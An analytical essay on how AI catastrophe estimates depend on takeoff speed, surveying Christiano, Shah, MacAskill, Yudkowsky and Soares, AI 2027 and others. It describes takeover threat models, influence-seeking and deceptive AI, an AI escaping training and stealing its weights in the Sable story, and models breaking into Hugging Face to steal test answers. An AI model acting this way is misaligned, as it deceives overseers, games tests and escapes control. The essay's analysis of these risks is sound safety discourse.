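Many plans for alignment rely on AI systems that are good enough to do safety research but not yet dangerous. In a slow takeoff these systems might be available for years, so people could check their work, find their typical mistakes and gradually trust them with more. In a fast takeoff they might be available for only weeks before their successors replace them.

Calendar time exaggerates this difference somewhat, since thousands of AI researchers working around the clock could do a lot in a month. How much their work would help depends on whether safety research can use so much labour at once, and on how much of it companies assign to safety instead of to making the next model more capable. Murphy was hopeful about the safety research itself, because he thought researchers working with near-AGI systems would see solutions that nobody can see before those systems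 exist.

Colbourn asked him how getting the AI to do your "alignment homework" could be even remotely safe. A misaligned assistant might produce research that looks good and protects its own goals, and people who can't solve a problem themselves may not be able to recognise a false solution. A longer takeoff gives them more time to check, but that doesn't help if checking is impossible in principle. AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over control of self-improvement to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

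Earlier AI could also help outside the laboratory. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that if current tools have longer to spread before an intelligence explosion, they could improve government decisions and help people coordinate. They could also spread misinformation and let more people make biological weapons. The post concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms, which is plausible but hard to check.

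### Losing control gradually

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* to replace the common picture of a single powerful AI that surprises its creators and quickly defeats humanity. He thought problems would be worse if progress was relatively fast (and in 2026 he said that an intelligence explosion would worsen misalignment), but he was scared "even if we have several years". The essay describes what could happen over those years if people fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. It therefore supports a value of b above zero, but it doesn't estimate how likely that failure is.

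The first half of the essay is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can reduce the number of reported crimes, for example, but fewer reports don't necessarily mean fewer crimes. An automated police force that trains on reports may learn to suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Companies may learn to raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People notice some of this and improve the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning, so people automate correcting it too, and that automation also pursues a measurable goal.

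People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, since they do get richer for a while. A country that slows down also falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Christiano gave another reason why reversal might become impossible. After society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, those workers are together much more powerful than humans and may not want the change undone.

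Barnett described a similar scenario in which the AI systems are almost perfectly aligned at first and deceive nobody. Over one to ten years, the share of the economy produced by AI and robots rises from 10% to nearly all of it. Humans retire and keep only nominal authority. AI values then drift until the AI systems decide to stop listening to humans. Within years or decades of the first AGI, humans are disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this somewhat likely but put the probability at no more than 50%, mainly because honest AI systems could predict the problem and suggest ways to avoid it.

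### A sudden failure of many systems

The second half of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that seek influence. Training selects whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has a good reason to perform well because doing so gains it more. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He found it very plausible that this would happen by default, but he also thought developers might shape a system's goals well before it was sophisticated enough to perform well just to gain influence.

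At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Some fail openly. For instance, an automated company might take its investors' money and disappear. But if people fix small failures well, there may never be a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to deal with the underlying problem. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could no longer recover if many systems failed together. At that point, systems that have behaved well for years may have more to gain by seizing influence than by cooperating. A war or a serious cyberattack sets off the first failures, which cause others. Afterwards, the surviving AI systems are too sophisticated for people to remove.

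In this story, AI ability might rise quite smoothly, but AI behaviour changes suddenly once the balance of power has shifted far enough. The takeover could be violent. A commenter on the essay complained that readers had missed the role of force, since by then all the armies that matter might be robotic.

Another commenter thought the old picture of a sudden takeover was still quite plausible, for example if developers had a lot of spare computing power when they found the last missing idea. Christiano replied that he considered fast takeoff one of several factors that make the risk worse. He wanted to show what failure looks like without them, so that people could separate doubts about a fast takeoff from doubts about whether there is any risk. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano similarly said that you could remove almost any of the factors he was about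 to discuss and some risk would remain.

### Smooth progress that breaks later

AI could pass human level gradually and still jump later. Progress could be gradual while people do most AI research and become explosive once AI systems do it, or a new method could cause a jump after years of steady improvement. Smooth progress so far is therefore weaker evidence against a later jump than it might seem.

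Pivocajs, another participant in the 2023 discussion, wrote that the world can look "Christiano-like" until it suddenly looks "Yudkowsky-like". Pivocajs thought a fast takeoff with an AI takeover and a continuous takeoff with many powerful systems were both plausible, and saw no decisive evidence for either. In the continuous case, the AI systems would be superintelligent compared with the civilisation of 2023, but perhaps not compared with the AI-assisted civilisation of their own time, so the usual arguments for a takeover might not apply. But Pivocajs thought things could still go horribly wrong in the way Christiano described, and that nobody had worked out such scenarios well enough to be very confident about them.

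From these considerations, Pivocajs estimated about an 80% chance of doom this century if somebody builds AGI before 2035, then lowered it to 75% after allowing 5–10% for being completely wrong about the reasoning. Pivocajs didn't define "doom" or give separate probabilities for the two kinds of takeoff. If we read "no decisive evidence" as even odds between them, the risk without a fast takeoff must be at least 50%, because even certain doom in the fast case would contribute only 50 of the 75 points.

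If AI transforms the economy for several years before a late break, the takeoff is slow by the definition used here, so the danger from the break counts toward b. As with Davidson's median case, measuring from a later starting point would make the takeoff fast, and the same danger would count toward a instead.

### Which routes separate the two risks

A slow takeoff gives people more time to make repairs, pass laws and work with earlier AI. This extra time mainly affects the difference between the risk of catastrophe under a fast takeoff and the risk under a slow one. Timely warnings also affect that difference, if people act on them. Faults that nobody can detect, superficial fixes and untrustworthy AI assistants raise the risk in both cases.

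A few dangers may be greater in a slow takeoff. Christiano's scenarios assume that society has already deployed AI widely, which he thought less likely the faster the takeoff. Murphy's worry about large numbers of developers also applies more to a slow takeoff. Both dangers raise b and so reduce a − b.

Competition can also shrink the difference in risk between a fast and a slow takeoff, by making a good response to the danger less likely. Suppose the risk is 50% without a good response from developers and governments and 20% with one, and that a fast takeoff leaves no time for a good response. The risk under a fast takeoff is then 50%. If a slow takeoff has an 80% chance of producing a good response, the risk under it is 26%, a difference of 24 points. If competition reduces that chance to 20%, the risk under a slow takeoff rises to 44% and the difference shrinks to 6 points, even though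 alignment is as difficult as before.

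## Estimates from authors who expect gradual progress

People who expect AI to improve gradually often put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or less. Many of them also think alignment is easier than pessimists do, and either belief could explain a low estimate. Asking how their estimates would change if they learned that progress will be sudden helps show which belief matters more. Rohin Shah has answered that question, and he explained his optimism at length in 2019, 2023 and 2025.

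### The 2019 interviews

In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated a roughly 10% chance that AI systems working against humans would cause human extinction. The estimate has no end date and assumes that the AI safety field has vanished, leaving behind its past work and some conscientious AI researchers. Shah had not adjusted it for other people's opinions. He first put the chance of avoiding extinction at "80 to 90%" and worried that 90% was too confident.

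The 10% estimate leaves out deliberate misuse. It probably also leaves out a slow loss of control in which AI systems end up running the economy without deceiving anyone, a scenario Shah considered entirely possible.

Shah's main reason for optimism was that AI would improve gradually. He expected AI systems to fail in small ways before any could fail in a way that killed everyone, and he expected researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom. As an example, he cited the large research effort that followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. He could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a weaker system deceiving people first.

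He had two less important reasons. He thought more capable systems would probably use concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception, which would make them easier to interpret. He also doubted that an AI system would consist of a goal plus a general ability to pursue any goal, as many classic arguments for AI risk assume. Systems trained by trial and error looked to him more like collections of rules of thumb. He saw this as a reason to trust those arguments less, not really as an argument for safety.

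When asked how much his optimism relied on each reason, Shah said gradual takeoff was the biggest, so his estimate of the chance of doom rose to 70% or more if AI leapt past human level within a week. Even then, he said, researchers might have seen the jump coming and been careful.

Shah stressed that gradual progress need not be slow in calendar time. He was worried about leaps, such as a system with twice human ability being followed a few months later by one with 10,000 times human ability. If AI instead passed through every level in between in eight months, that would be a fast takeoff with little time for repairs, but Shah's 70% was not an estimate for that case. His two numbers therefore reflect how much he feared a jump, and only partly how much he feared speed.

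About five months later, Shah summarised the interview in his newsletter and wrote that three of his four arguments would be quite weak if takeoff were discontinuous, because people might not see problems in advance, AI systems might not use familiar concepts, and developers might have more reason to race. The fourth, his doubts about the classic picture of an AI with a separate goal, would still hold. He kept the 90% figure but described it as the chance that AI would not cause "x-risk". That term usually means any existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of control, so the estimate now covered a broader event.

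He argued that racing slightly faster gives a developer slightly more power but also slightly raises the risk of extinction, which would kill the developer too, so every developer would do best by being careful. He said he would worry more if people disagreed about whether the risk was real, or if a small lead could bring a decisive advantage. This part of his case now looks much weaker, because the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 described companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

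By Shah's account, gradual progress did more than easy alignment to keep his 2019 estimate low. But that effect depended on his trust in researchers. Someone who expects equally gradual progress, but expects developers to patch symptoms until the faults are too well hidden to find, would have no reason to arrive at 90%.

AI Impacts also interviewed Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Adam Gleave that year. In his summary of all four conversations, Shah found three main points of agreement:

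- They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk, and they thought sudden jumps in AI progress were fairly unlikely.
- They thought the problem would be easier to solve later, when people knew more about it and had more evidence from powerful systems.
- They expected ordinary machine learning researchers to try to fix it as the evidence grew.

The second and third points also depend on gradual progress, since a sudden jump would leave no time to gather evidence later. The four men had different reasons for optimism. Hanson's case relied most on the pace of progress. He thought intelligence was a large set of fairly narrow tools that people would have to find one by one, so he expected AI to take centuries. That timeline implies a very low risk for this century, however hard alignment is. Hanson also argued that economists usually find the possible losses are limited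 when someone hires an agent smarter than themselves. Shah agreed with most of what Hanson said, but thought this claim was "crazy" if the agent is perfectly rational.

Shah also pointed out that gradual improvement could look sudden by some measures. If most tasks depend on a few basic abilities, such as learning from other people's culture, AI could overtake humans at many tasks at about the same time, when those abilities reach human level.

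Gleave relied more on alignment. He gave about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as in a caricature of the view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, in which any design without a mathematical foundation is unsafe. His figure is for the difficulty of the problem, while Shah's 10% is for extinction and Christiano's figure is a loss of roughly 10% of the future's expected value, so the three aren't comparable. Gleave also doubted that an AI system starting with no money or legal rights could defeat all of humanity. He conceded that a sudden jump in ability might make it possible, but saw little reason to expect one.

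We can't infer from these four whether expecting gradual progress makes people optimistic, because the conversations were specifically with optimists. Christiano's *What failure looks like*, published the same year, describes how gradual progress could end in disaster.

### Shah's reasons after 2019

By 2023, Shah was working on AI safety at DeepMind. In an interview that year, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he was much less willing to choose a number. He set aside misuse and wider risks such as war between great powers because his opinion of those changed from day to day. For misalignment alone, he said that positions "more than 1% and less than 50% all feel pretty justifiable", but he named no date. He said his earlier answers had been more consistent only because people asked so often that he had started repeating himself.

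The range is wide because Shah thought nobody, including the people who had thought about it most, had good reasons to be confident about how hard alignment would be. He offered a few small grounds for hope. One was that intelligent beings don't always pursue power or even their own clear interests. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander once told fellow medical students that guessing on an important multiple-choice exam would raise their expected score, and they still refused to guess. Another was that societies sometimes cooperate on safety, which is why planes rarely crash. Shah said arguments like these shouldn't change anyone's mind by much.

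His view of takeoff had barely changed. He still expected AI to improve continuously, with no single point at which "everything goes crazy", though he thought the pace would feel "crazy fast" by normal human standards. So the spread from 1% to 50% mostly reflects uncertainty about alignment. He considered estimates in that range reasonable, but did not offer its midpoint as his own.

In December 2025, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind but speaking for himself, gave Rob Wiblin another interview, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours released in 2026. His first reason for optimism was now that he knew of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, where previously it had been gradual progress. He found such misalignment plausible enough to spend his career trying to prevent it, but according to Wiblin, he thinks it is unlikely.

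One common argument is that developers will accidentally train AI systems to deceive them, and Shah agreed that this could easily happen. But developers train models by trial and error on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, so he expected a deceptive model to learn to cheat for a high score over that period. Taking over the world makes sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. Short-term cheating might generalise into such goals, but he saw no reason to assume it would. He also thought that in most published examples of AI "scheming", the model seemed to be either playing an evil AI from science fiction or protecting values that were arguably good.

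This argument depends on how companies train their models, and it weakens if companies start training them on tasks that last many months. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved roughly as Shah's argument predicts, since they did it to steal the answers to a test. But the break-in also shows that an AI system can do serious damage without any long-term goal.

Shah's second reason, which he had also given in 2019, was that people will see many of the problems in advance and work on them. This time he was more careful about it. He said a misaligned system might behave well until it knows it is powerful enough to succeed, so safety methods have to keep working past that point even though nobody can test them there. He also gave little weight to how well today's models behave, because he had become worried about superhuman systems whose work people might be unable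 to check, and current models aren't superhuman in that way.

### An explosion that takes years

Shah expects an intelligence explosion eventually, but he thinks many people expect it too soon because they confuse better tools with more researchers. In the explanation of economic growth he favours, new ideas get harder to find over time, while better tools make them easier to find, and the two effects roughly cancel. For most of history, growth still sped up because richer societies supported more people, who had more ideas. That effect faded after about 1800, when people stopped turning extra wealth into larger families. AI could bring it back, since a system that has its own research ideas can be copied as many times as the available computing power allows.

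By this reasoning, an AI that writes code far better than any human is still mostly a tool. Shah compared it to the microscope and to the software that replaced drawing computer chips by hand. He guessed that chip designers became ten times as productive, but chips kept improving at about the same steady rate. He also cited work by his team and the research group Epoch AI that combined many benchmarks into a single measure of AI ability. Progress on that measure since 2020 was close to a straight line. But the data end in 2025, and steady progress before AI can have research ideas of its own is weak evidence of what happens afterwards.

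He thought the first AI systems able to automate AI research would be inefficient, following many dead ends a human would avoid, and might cost more than human researchers. Progress would speed up as the systems became cheaper. He therefore expected the explosion to take years rather than months from the point where AI barely matches human AI researchers. He thought reaching that point might take a decade.

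Shah told Wiblin that even in an explosion, progress would probably stay smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it. He also expects technical safety research to speed up along with everything else, because by then it will closely resemble the research that makes AI more capable. Companies would only need to devote the computing power to it. He was less hopeful about governance, because it requires different skills and the people who do it may not want to hand their work to AI.

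Shah was optimistic in 2019 mainly because he expected gradual progress, but by 2025 it was mainly because he doubted the case for misalignment. A takeoff of a few months would still worry him, particularly because governments couldn't keep up, but his main argument would hold if the takeoff happened without a jump.

### MacAskill's range and his milder explosion

The philosopher William MacAskill expects AI progress to accelerate enormously, so he counts as a gradualist only in comparison with people who expect something more extreme. In a forum exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, he called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" and gave 1–40% as an example. He thinks the views in that range call for the same response, which is to take many partial measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. His own estimate is at the lower end. He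 said in the same exchange that he had given 1–10% for existential risk from AI, depending on what exactly that means. He set no end date for either range. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who knows MacAskill, guessed that he puts the chance of a takeover at about 5%.

In March 2025, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He expected the technological change that followed to be too fast and recommended slowing it down. But his best guess is that the first year after AI fully automates AI research will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. Others predict ten years' worth or more, which MacAskill considers 10–20% likely. That is his probability of a fast takeoff if "fast" means at least ten years' worth of progress in that first year, though a looser definition could also include five years'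 worth.

He suggested that this disagreement may explain much of why he is more optimistic than researchers such as Carl Shulman, who expects a larger explosion. Authors rarely attribute a gap between their estimates so directly to takeoff. With a few assumptions, we can check whether the estimates are consistent with his explanation.

Suppose MacAskill's total is 5% and he gives a large explosion a 15% chance. A blogger who reviewed the same book reports Shulman's estimate as 20%, without saying what event it refers to. If all of MacAskill's risk came from large explosions, the risk given one would be about 33%, and to reach 20% by changing only his view of takeoff, he would have to raise the chance of a large explosion from 15% to 60%. If only half of his risk came from large explosions, the risk given one would be about 17%. Even certainty that one was coming would not bring his total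 to 20%, so takeoff could explain only part of the gap.

If MacAskill's total is 10%, the limits are looser. If half of that risk comes from large explosions, raising their chance to a little over 50% would be enough. So he may be right about the gap with Shulman, but only if he thinks large explosions are far more dangerous than the smaller one he expects.

MacAskill puts the total risk at 5% and the chance of a large explosion at 15%, so his estimate of the risk given such an explosion can be at most one in three. Somebody who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless would put that risk close to certainty. MacAskill's takeoff forecast may therefore account for much of his disagreement with Shulman, while his view of alignment accounts for more of his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

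MacAskill's expectations about the shape of takeoff also affect what he recommends. He leans towards thinking that faster AI development now is mildly good, though he says he changes his mind about it. If AI research is automated sooner, less computing power will be available for the intelligence explosion, so it should be slower and stop earlier. Society would also recognise the issue sooner. An author who thought smaller and larger explosions were equally dangerous would have little reason to accept faster development now in exchange for a smaller explosion later.

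### Low estimates for narrower events

In 2023, Matthew Barnett described a hopeful scenario in which AI progresses without big jumps and regulation is timely. He also gave a probability "in the single digits" that AI systems will suddenly take over the world without human consent and then quickly kill everyone. He gave a higher but unspecified probability to human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

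Barnett's definition requires a sudden takeover, so anyone who expects smooth progress and cautious regulation will tend to give it a low probability, whatever they think of alignment. He was also optimistic about alignment. He expected training on a wide range of situations to produce mostly friendly systems, because being good is usually simpler than lying, and he thought any remaining misalignment would be slight.

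Humans lose control even in the hopeful scenario, which Barnett thought the most likely. Competition forces companies to automate every kind of job, including management, until AI systems effectively run the world. Wages fall to nearly zero, and a large welfare state supports people who owned no capital. Barnett thought most people would be materially better off than in 2023. One reader objected that subtle misalignment could still destroy nearly all of the future's value. In Barnett's account, gradual progress seems to shift risk from a sudden takeover to a slow one at least as much as it reduces the risk, and his single-digit estimate covers only a sudden takeover.

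The blogger who cited Shulman's figure gives an estimate of 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, with no end date. It is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly:

- There is a 90% chance that people build superintelligent AI agents.
- There is a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned.
- If so, there is a 30% chance that deliberate work on alignment also fails.
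- There is a 40% chance that no alarming near miss leads people to shut the AI down.
- There is an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

Since the steps are separate, we can change them one at a time and see which ones keep the estimate low.

| Change to the blogger's assumptions | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.6% |
| Near misses never lead to a shutdown | 6.5% |
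| Near misses never lead to a shutdown, and alignment work is half as likely to succeed | 14% |
| Both ordinary training and alignment work are certain to fail | 29% |
| Both are certain to fail, and near misses never lead to a shutdown | 72% |

The step about near misses depends most clearly on takeoff. The blogger would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to world-destroying with nothing in between, and expects something worse than Chernobyl to happen first. A fast takeoff could remove the chance to shut AI down after such a warning. It could also make alignment less likely to succeed, because the blogger expects years of AI help with the research. With both changes, the estimate rises about fivefold, to 14%. If alignment were certain to fail, the estimate would rise elevenfold, even with the same chance of shutting the AI down. The assumption that alignment is fairly easy therefore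 lowers this estimate more than the assumption of gradual progress does.

The 2.6% may be too low for another reason. An AI that stays misaligned through ordinary training and years of deliberate work probably has faults that are hard to see. It seems less likely than other AIs to cause an obvious near miss, so a 60% chance of a shutdown at that stage seems too high.

The blogger and Shah also disagree about the evidence. Part of the blogger's case for easy alignment is that current models are friendly and that their written reasoning doesn't show them plotting to take over. Shah considers the good behaviour of current models weak evidence, because they can't yet do the things that would make them hard to oversee. If Shah is right, there is less evidence than it seems for the blogger's 70% chance that ordinary training is enough.

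The same blogger separately estimates a chance of about 8% that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future. That is three times the estimate for misalignment, and the arguments about near misses and friendly training do little to reduce it.

### Doubting an explosion without feeling safe

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin in July 2026 that AI systems improving AI systems probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. He thinks AI as capable as humans could easily be more than ten years away. His median date is 2038 for AI that is capable of taking over the world and has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. But he can't rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

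Ord also expects a delay after superintelligence. He compares an AI that has become extremely intelligent inside a data centre to a brilliant new graduate. Such an AI might be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but it would lack the experience and relationships needed to run Apple. He guesses that going from entry-level to senior-level performance could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. On that view, AI could become superintelligent quickly while the economy changed slowly.

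Ord still thinks even a temporary acceleration would add to the danger, and he wants a moratorium on superintelligence that ends only if society finds a compelling case for lifting it. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. He considers a slower takeoff safer largely because of what governments might do with the time. Gradual progress would make the threat visible, which could persuade the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence.

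David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, thinks that even AI systems that faithfully obey their operators could leave humanity powerless, because economic and political competition would gradually push people out of the decisions that shape the future. In August 2025, he gave a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, by which he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. This is much broader than the extinction to which Shah gave 10%, and it can happen without a fast takeoff or a failure of alignment.

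## Estimates from authors who expect an intelligence explosion, and whether they need one

The highest published estimates of catastrophe mostly come from people who expect an intelligence explosion, but this expectation doesn't seem to fully explain them. Some people who expect an explosion give fairly moderate estimates, and the best-known pessimists say they would be almost as worried without one.

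### Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Soares expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's. They set no date, though they think somebody will eventually build one unless governments prevent it. Soares's 77% from 2021 isn't directly comparable to this conditional claim, because it covered only the years to 2070 and included the chance that nobody would build such AI by then.

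Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls Yudkowsky telling the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Taken literally, that is stronger than the book's claim, because it leaves almost no chance that governments stop the technology in time. An estimate this high also can't depend much on a fast takeoff unless Yudkowsky is almost certain of one. According to Max Harms, who works at MIRI, Yudkowsky considers an explosion from self-improvement at least somewhat likely. If he gave a fast takeoff an 80% chance, he would have to put the risk without one at 97.5% or more. For that risk to be as low as 50%, he would have to be 99% sure of a fast takeoff.

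Most of the book's argument isn't about speed. Developers train an AI by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until its outputs look right, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to protect its queen. What it wants may match the developers' wishes only in situations like those in training. For example, evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, and humans ended up craving ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals at least as strange, to see little use in keeping humans around, and to win any conflict with them.

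They compare alignment to three kinds of engineering to explain why developers won't fix this in time. Faults in a space probe often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond. A computer security system has to withstand an intelligent opponent looking for the one case its designers missed. Only the reactor comparison is mainly about speed; a probe, for example, can fail after launch even if it took ten years to build.

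They also tell a story about an AI called Sable. Its developers set it to think for 16 hours overnight, using a new technique that lets it follow many lines of thought in parallel. It finds a way around its training, steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Sable becomes a true superintelligence only after humans have lost control. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that a takeover doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

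Kraus finds the world around Sable implausible. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI laws, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. The response to the Hugging Face breach in 2026 supports him. Companies and legislators are less oblivious than the people in the story, though they may still handle the danger badly.

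### The authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company whose AI goes from automating most coding to superintelligence within 2027. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and its misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and aligns its AI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland wrote most of the scenario, Romeo Dean worked on the computing forecasts, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text.

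Kokotajlo's estimate is the highest in the group. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that publishes articles about AI, reports that on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* he gave a 70% chance of things going horribly wrong. The reported estimate specifies neither an exact event nor a date. Elsewhere, he puts the risk of a total catastrophe at 15% under a ten-year deal between the US and China, and his team gives such a deal a 5–20% chance. If the 70% refers to roughly the same outcome, his risk without a deal would be between 73% and 84%. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he therefore thinks a decade of careful, cooperative work would remove most of the danger.

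Lifland is less certain about both takeoff and alignment. He told Filan in August 2026 that his median date for superintelligence was probably 2036. His median time from automated coder to superintelligence is two years, so he thinks the chance of it taking a year or less is below 50%. The chance of a fast takeoff would be higher if we measured from AI that matches top human experts. Kokotajlo's median dates were 2029 for the automated coder and 2030 for AI at that level. Both men's forecasts for superintelligence cover a very wide range. In January 2026, the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

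Lifland told Filan that he was "just generally confused" about how likely alignment was to go well. The team made the AI in the scenario misaligned partly because that was already their median view. They had no model of alignment comparable to their model of takeoff. Lifland has since tried a very simple one, in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company uses for alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. He doubts it will be useful until someone can work out how strongly training shapes an AI's goals.

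If a misaligned AI took control, Lifland thinks the chance that it would kill all humans is less than 50%, though many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping humans alive would take few of the AI's resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough for it to spare them.

The hopeful ending shows that the authors think a fast takeoff is dangerous because it leaves too little time for alignment. They tried to write a version in which humanity survives even if alignment takes much longer than two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't find a realistic way for the US and China to allow that much time. A naturally slow takeoff would provide that time without a deal between the two countries, but it wouldn't end the race.

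### Byrnes's missing algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects a more sudden takeoff than *AI 2027* forecasts. He uses "doom" to mean human extinction and is baffled that reasonable people put the chance at 50% or less. That implies his own estimate is above 50%, though he doesn't tie it to a date.

Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He expects researchers to discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the one the human brain uses, and has tended to say that powerful AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. He concludes that there is a compact, very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has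 found yet.

He also thinks that most of the work on such an algorithm comes before it does anything impressive. Language models are useful early because they imitate an enormous amount of human writing. A brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding by itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from scratch. Byrnes argues that an algorithm that could learn that much could keep improving with little extra research. He guesses that getting from the first clear signs of progress to superintelligence would take 0–30 person-years of work, whereas *AI 2027* puts the figure in the millions. This would take at most about two calendar years, and it might happen within a single training run.

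The takeoff Byrnes describes doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He assumes that once people have the right algorithm, improving it is easy, so ordinary human effort is enough. He thinks the important part will be over by the time AI can do excellent AI research. *AI 2027* instead assumes that AI gets steadily harder to improve, but that automated researchers more than make up for the added difficulty.

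One objection is that AI would become useful gradually, because a machine's advantages, such as speed and the ability to copy itself, would make up for its weaknesses well before it matched humans in other ways. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs some bottleneck that lets AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. Another critic points out that several different designs for language models perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that researchers have found most of what matters and are now limited by scale. But those designs could share a weakness that brains don't have.

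Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time despite a large prize. He expects language models to be only a helpful tool in finding the new algorithm. Even if they found it on their own, he isn't sure he would care, because he worries about what happens after the discovery.

Several of Byrnes's reasons for pessimism depend on a sudden takeoff. He thinks the new AI would need so little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card, that tens of thousands of groups could train it and governments couldn't control them. He also expects that any brain-like AI able to help with alignment would find it easier to invent superintelligence. But he thinks the new algorithm would also be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models. If he became convinced that language models will reach superintelligence, he would have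 reason to lower both the probability he gives a sudden takeoff and his two conditional estimates of catastrophe. His estimates therefore don't isolate the effect of a sudden takeoff.

### Similar explosions, lower estimates

Buck Shlegeris wrote in 2026 that the AI Futures Model is pretty similar to his own views on how long AI will take to get from a weak form of general intelligence to superintelligence. MacAskill lists Shlegeris, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano among people who broadly share MacAskill's picture of the risk, in which an AI takeover is something like 1–40% likely.

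If Shlegeris and Kokotajlo have the same takeoff weight, Kitagawa's method attributes the whole gap between them to their conditional estimates. That gap is at least 30 points if Shlegeris's estimate is 40% or lower. The comparison is rough because the range is MacAskill's description, not Shlegeris's own number, "horribly wrong" may cover more than a takeover, and different authors put different inputs into the AI Futures Model. Still, two people with similar expectations about an explosion can evidently reach quite different conclusions about whether humanity survives it.

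Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares fail to justify their claim that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. He expects AI to keep improving until superintelligence is built, so the world will be very different by then, and he thinks this affects whether alignment succeeds. Shulman and MacAskill both expect AI progress to speed up enormously, but Shulman's reported 20% and MacAskill's 1–10% are also far below near certainty. Someone who expects an explosion could therefore hold almost any estimate above a few percent.

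### Collier's objection

The 2025 book started a dispute about whether near certainty of catastrophe requires a sudden jump in AI ability. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, argued that the book relies on a fast takeoff without defending that assumption. She defined a fast takeoff as rapid, sharp progress from subhuman to superhuman ability at most or all intellectual tasks, and she found only two sentences about it in the introduction.

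Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence, and they think we will fail because people rarely solve a hard technical problem without learning from their mistakes. Collier answers that the one-chance claim holds only if today's AI is so different from superintelligence that studying it teaches us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if fairly quick, she thinks developers will get more than one try. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but that it has spent plenty of time in between.

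Collier also complains that the conclusion stayed the same while the technology changed. By her account, Yudkowsky expected in 2006 that programmers would write an AI by hand and that its values would change suddenly as it improved itself. In the book, the AI gets strange values from its training instead. To Collier, keeping the same conclusion suggests that the authors aren't responding to evidence. Harms disputes her history and says the old worry was that nobody knew how to specify the right values. If Collier is right about the history, though, the newer argument depends less on a fast takeoff, because an AI can come out of training with the wrong values without an intelligence explosion.

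Yudkowsky, who had argued for sudden progress in the 2021 debates, told Collier that the book's case doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Harms made the same point at length. He agrees that a long period with weaker AI would help, as long as it doesn't make people overconfident. But he compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Even though we know a lot about flying spacecraft, he says, we would get only one attempt to deflect it, because a failure would kill everyone. Harms reads Yudkowsky as saying that current alignment research is relevant but insufficient.

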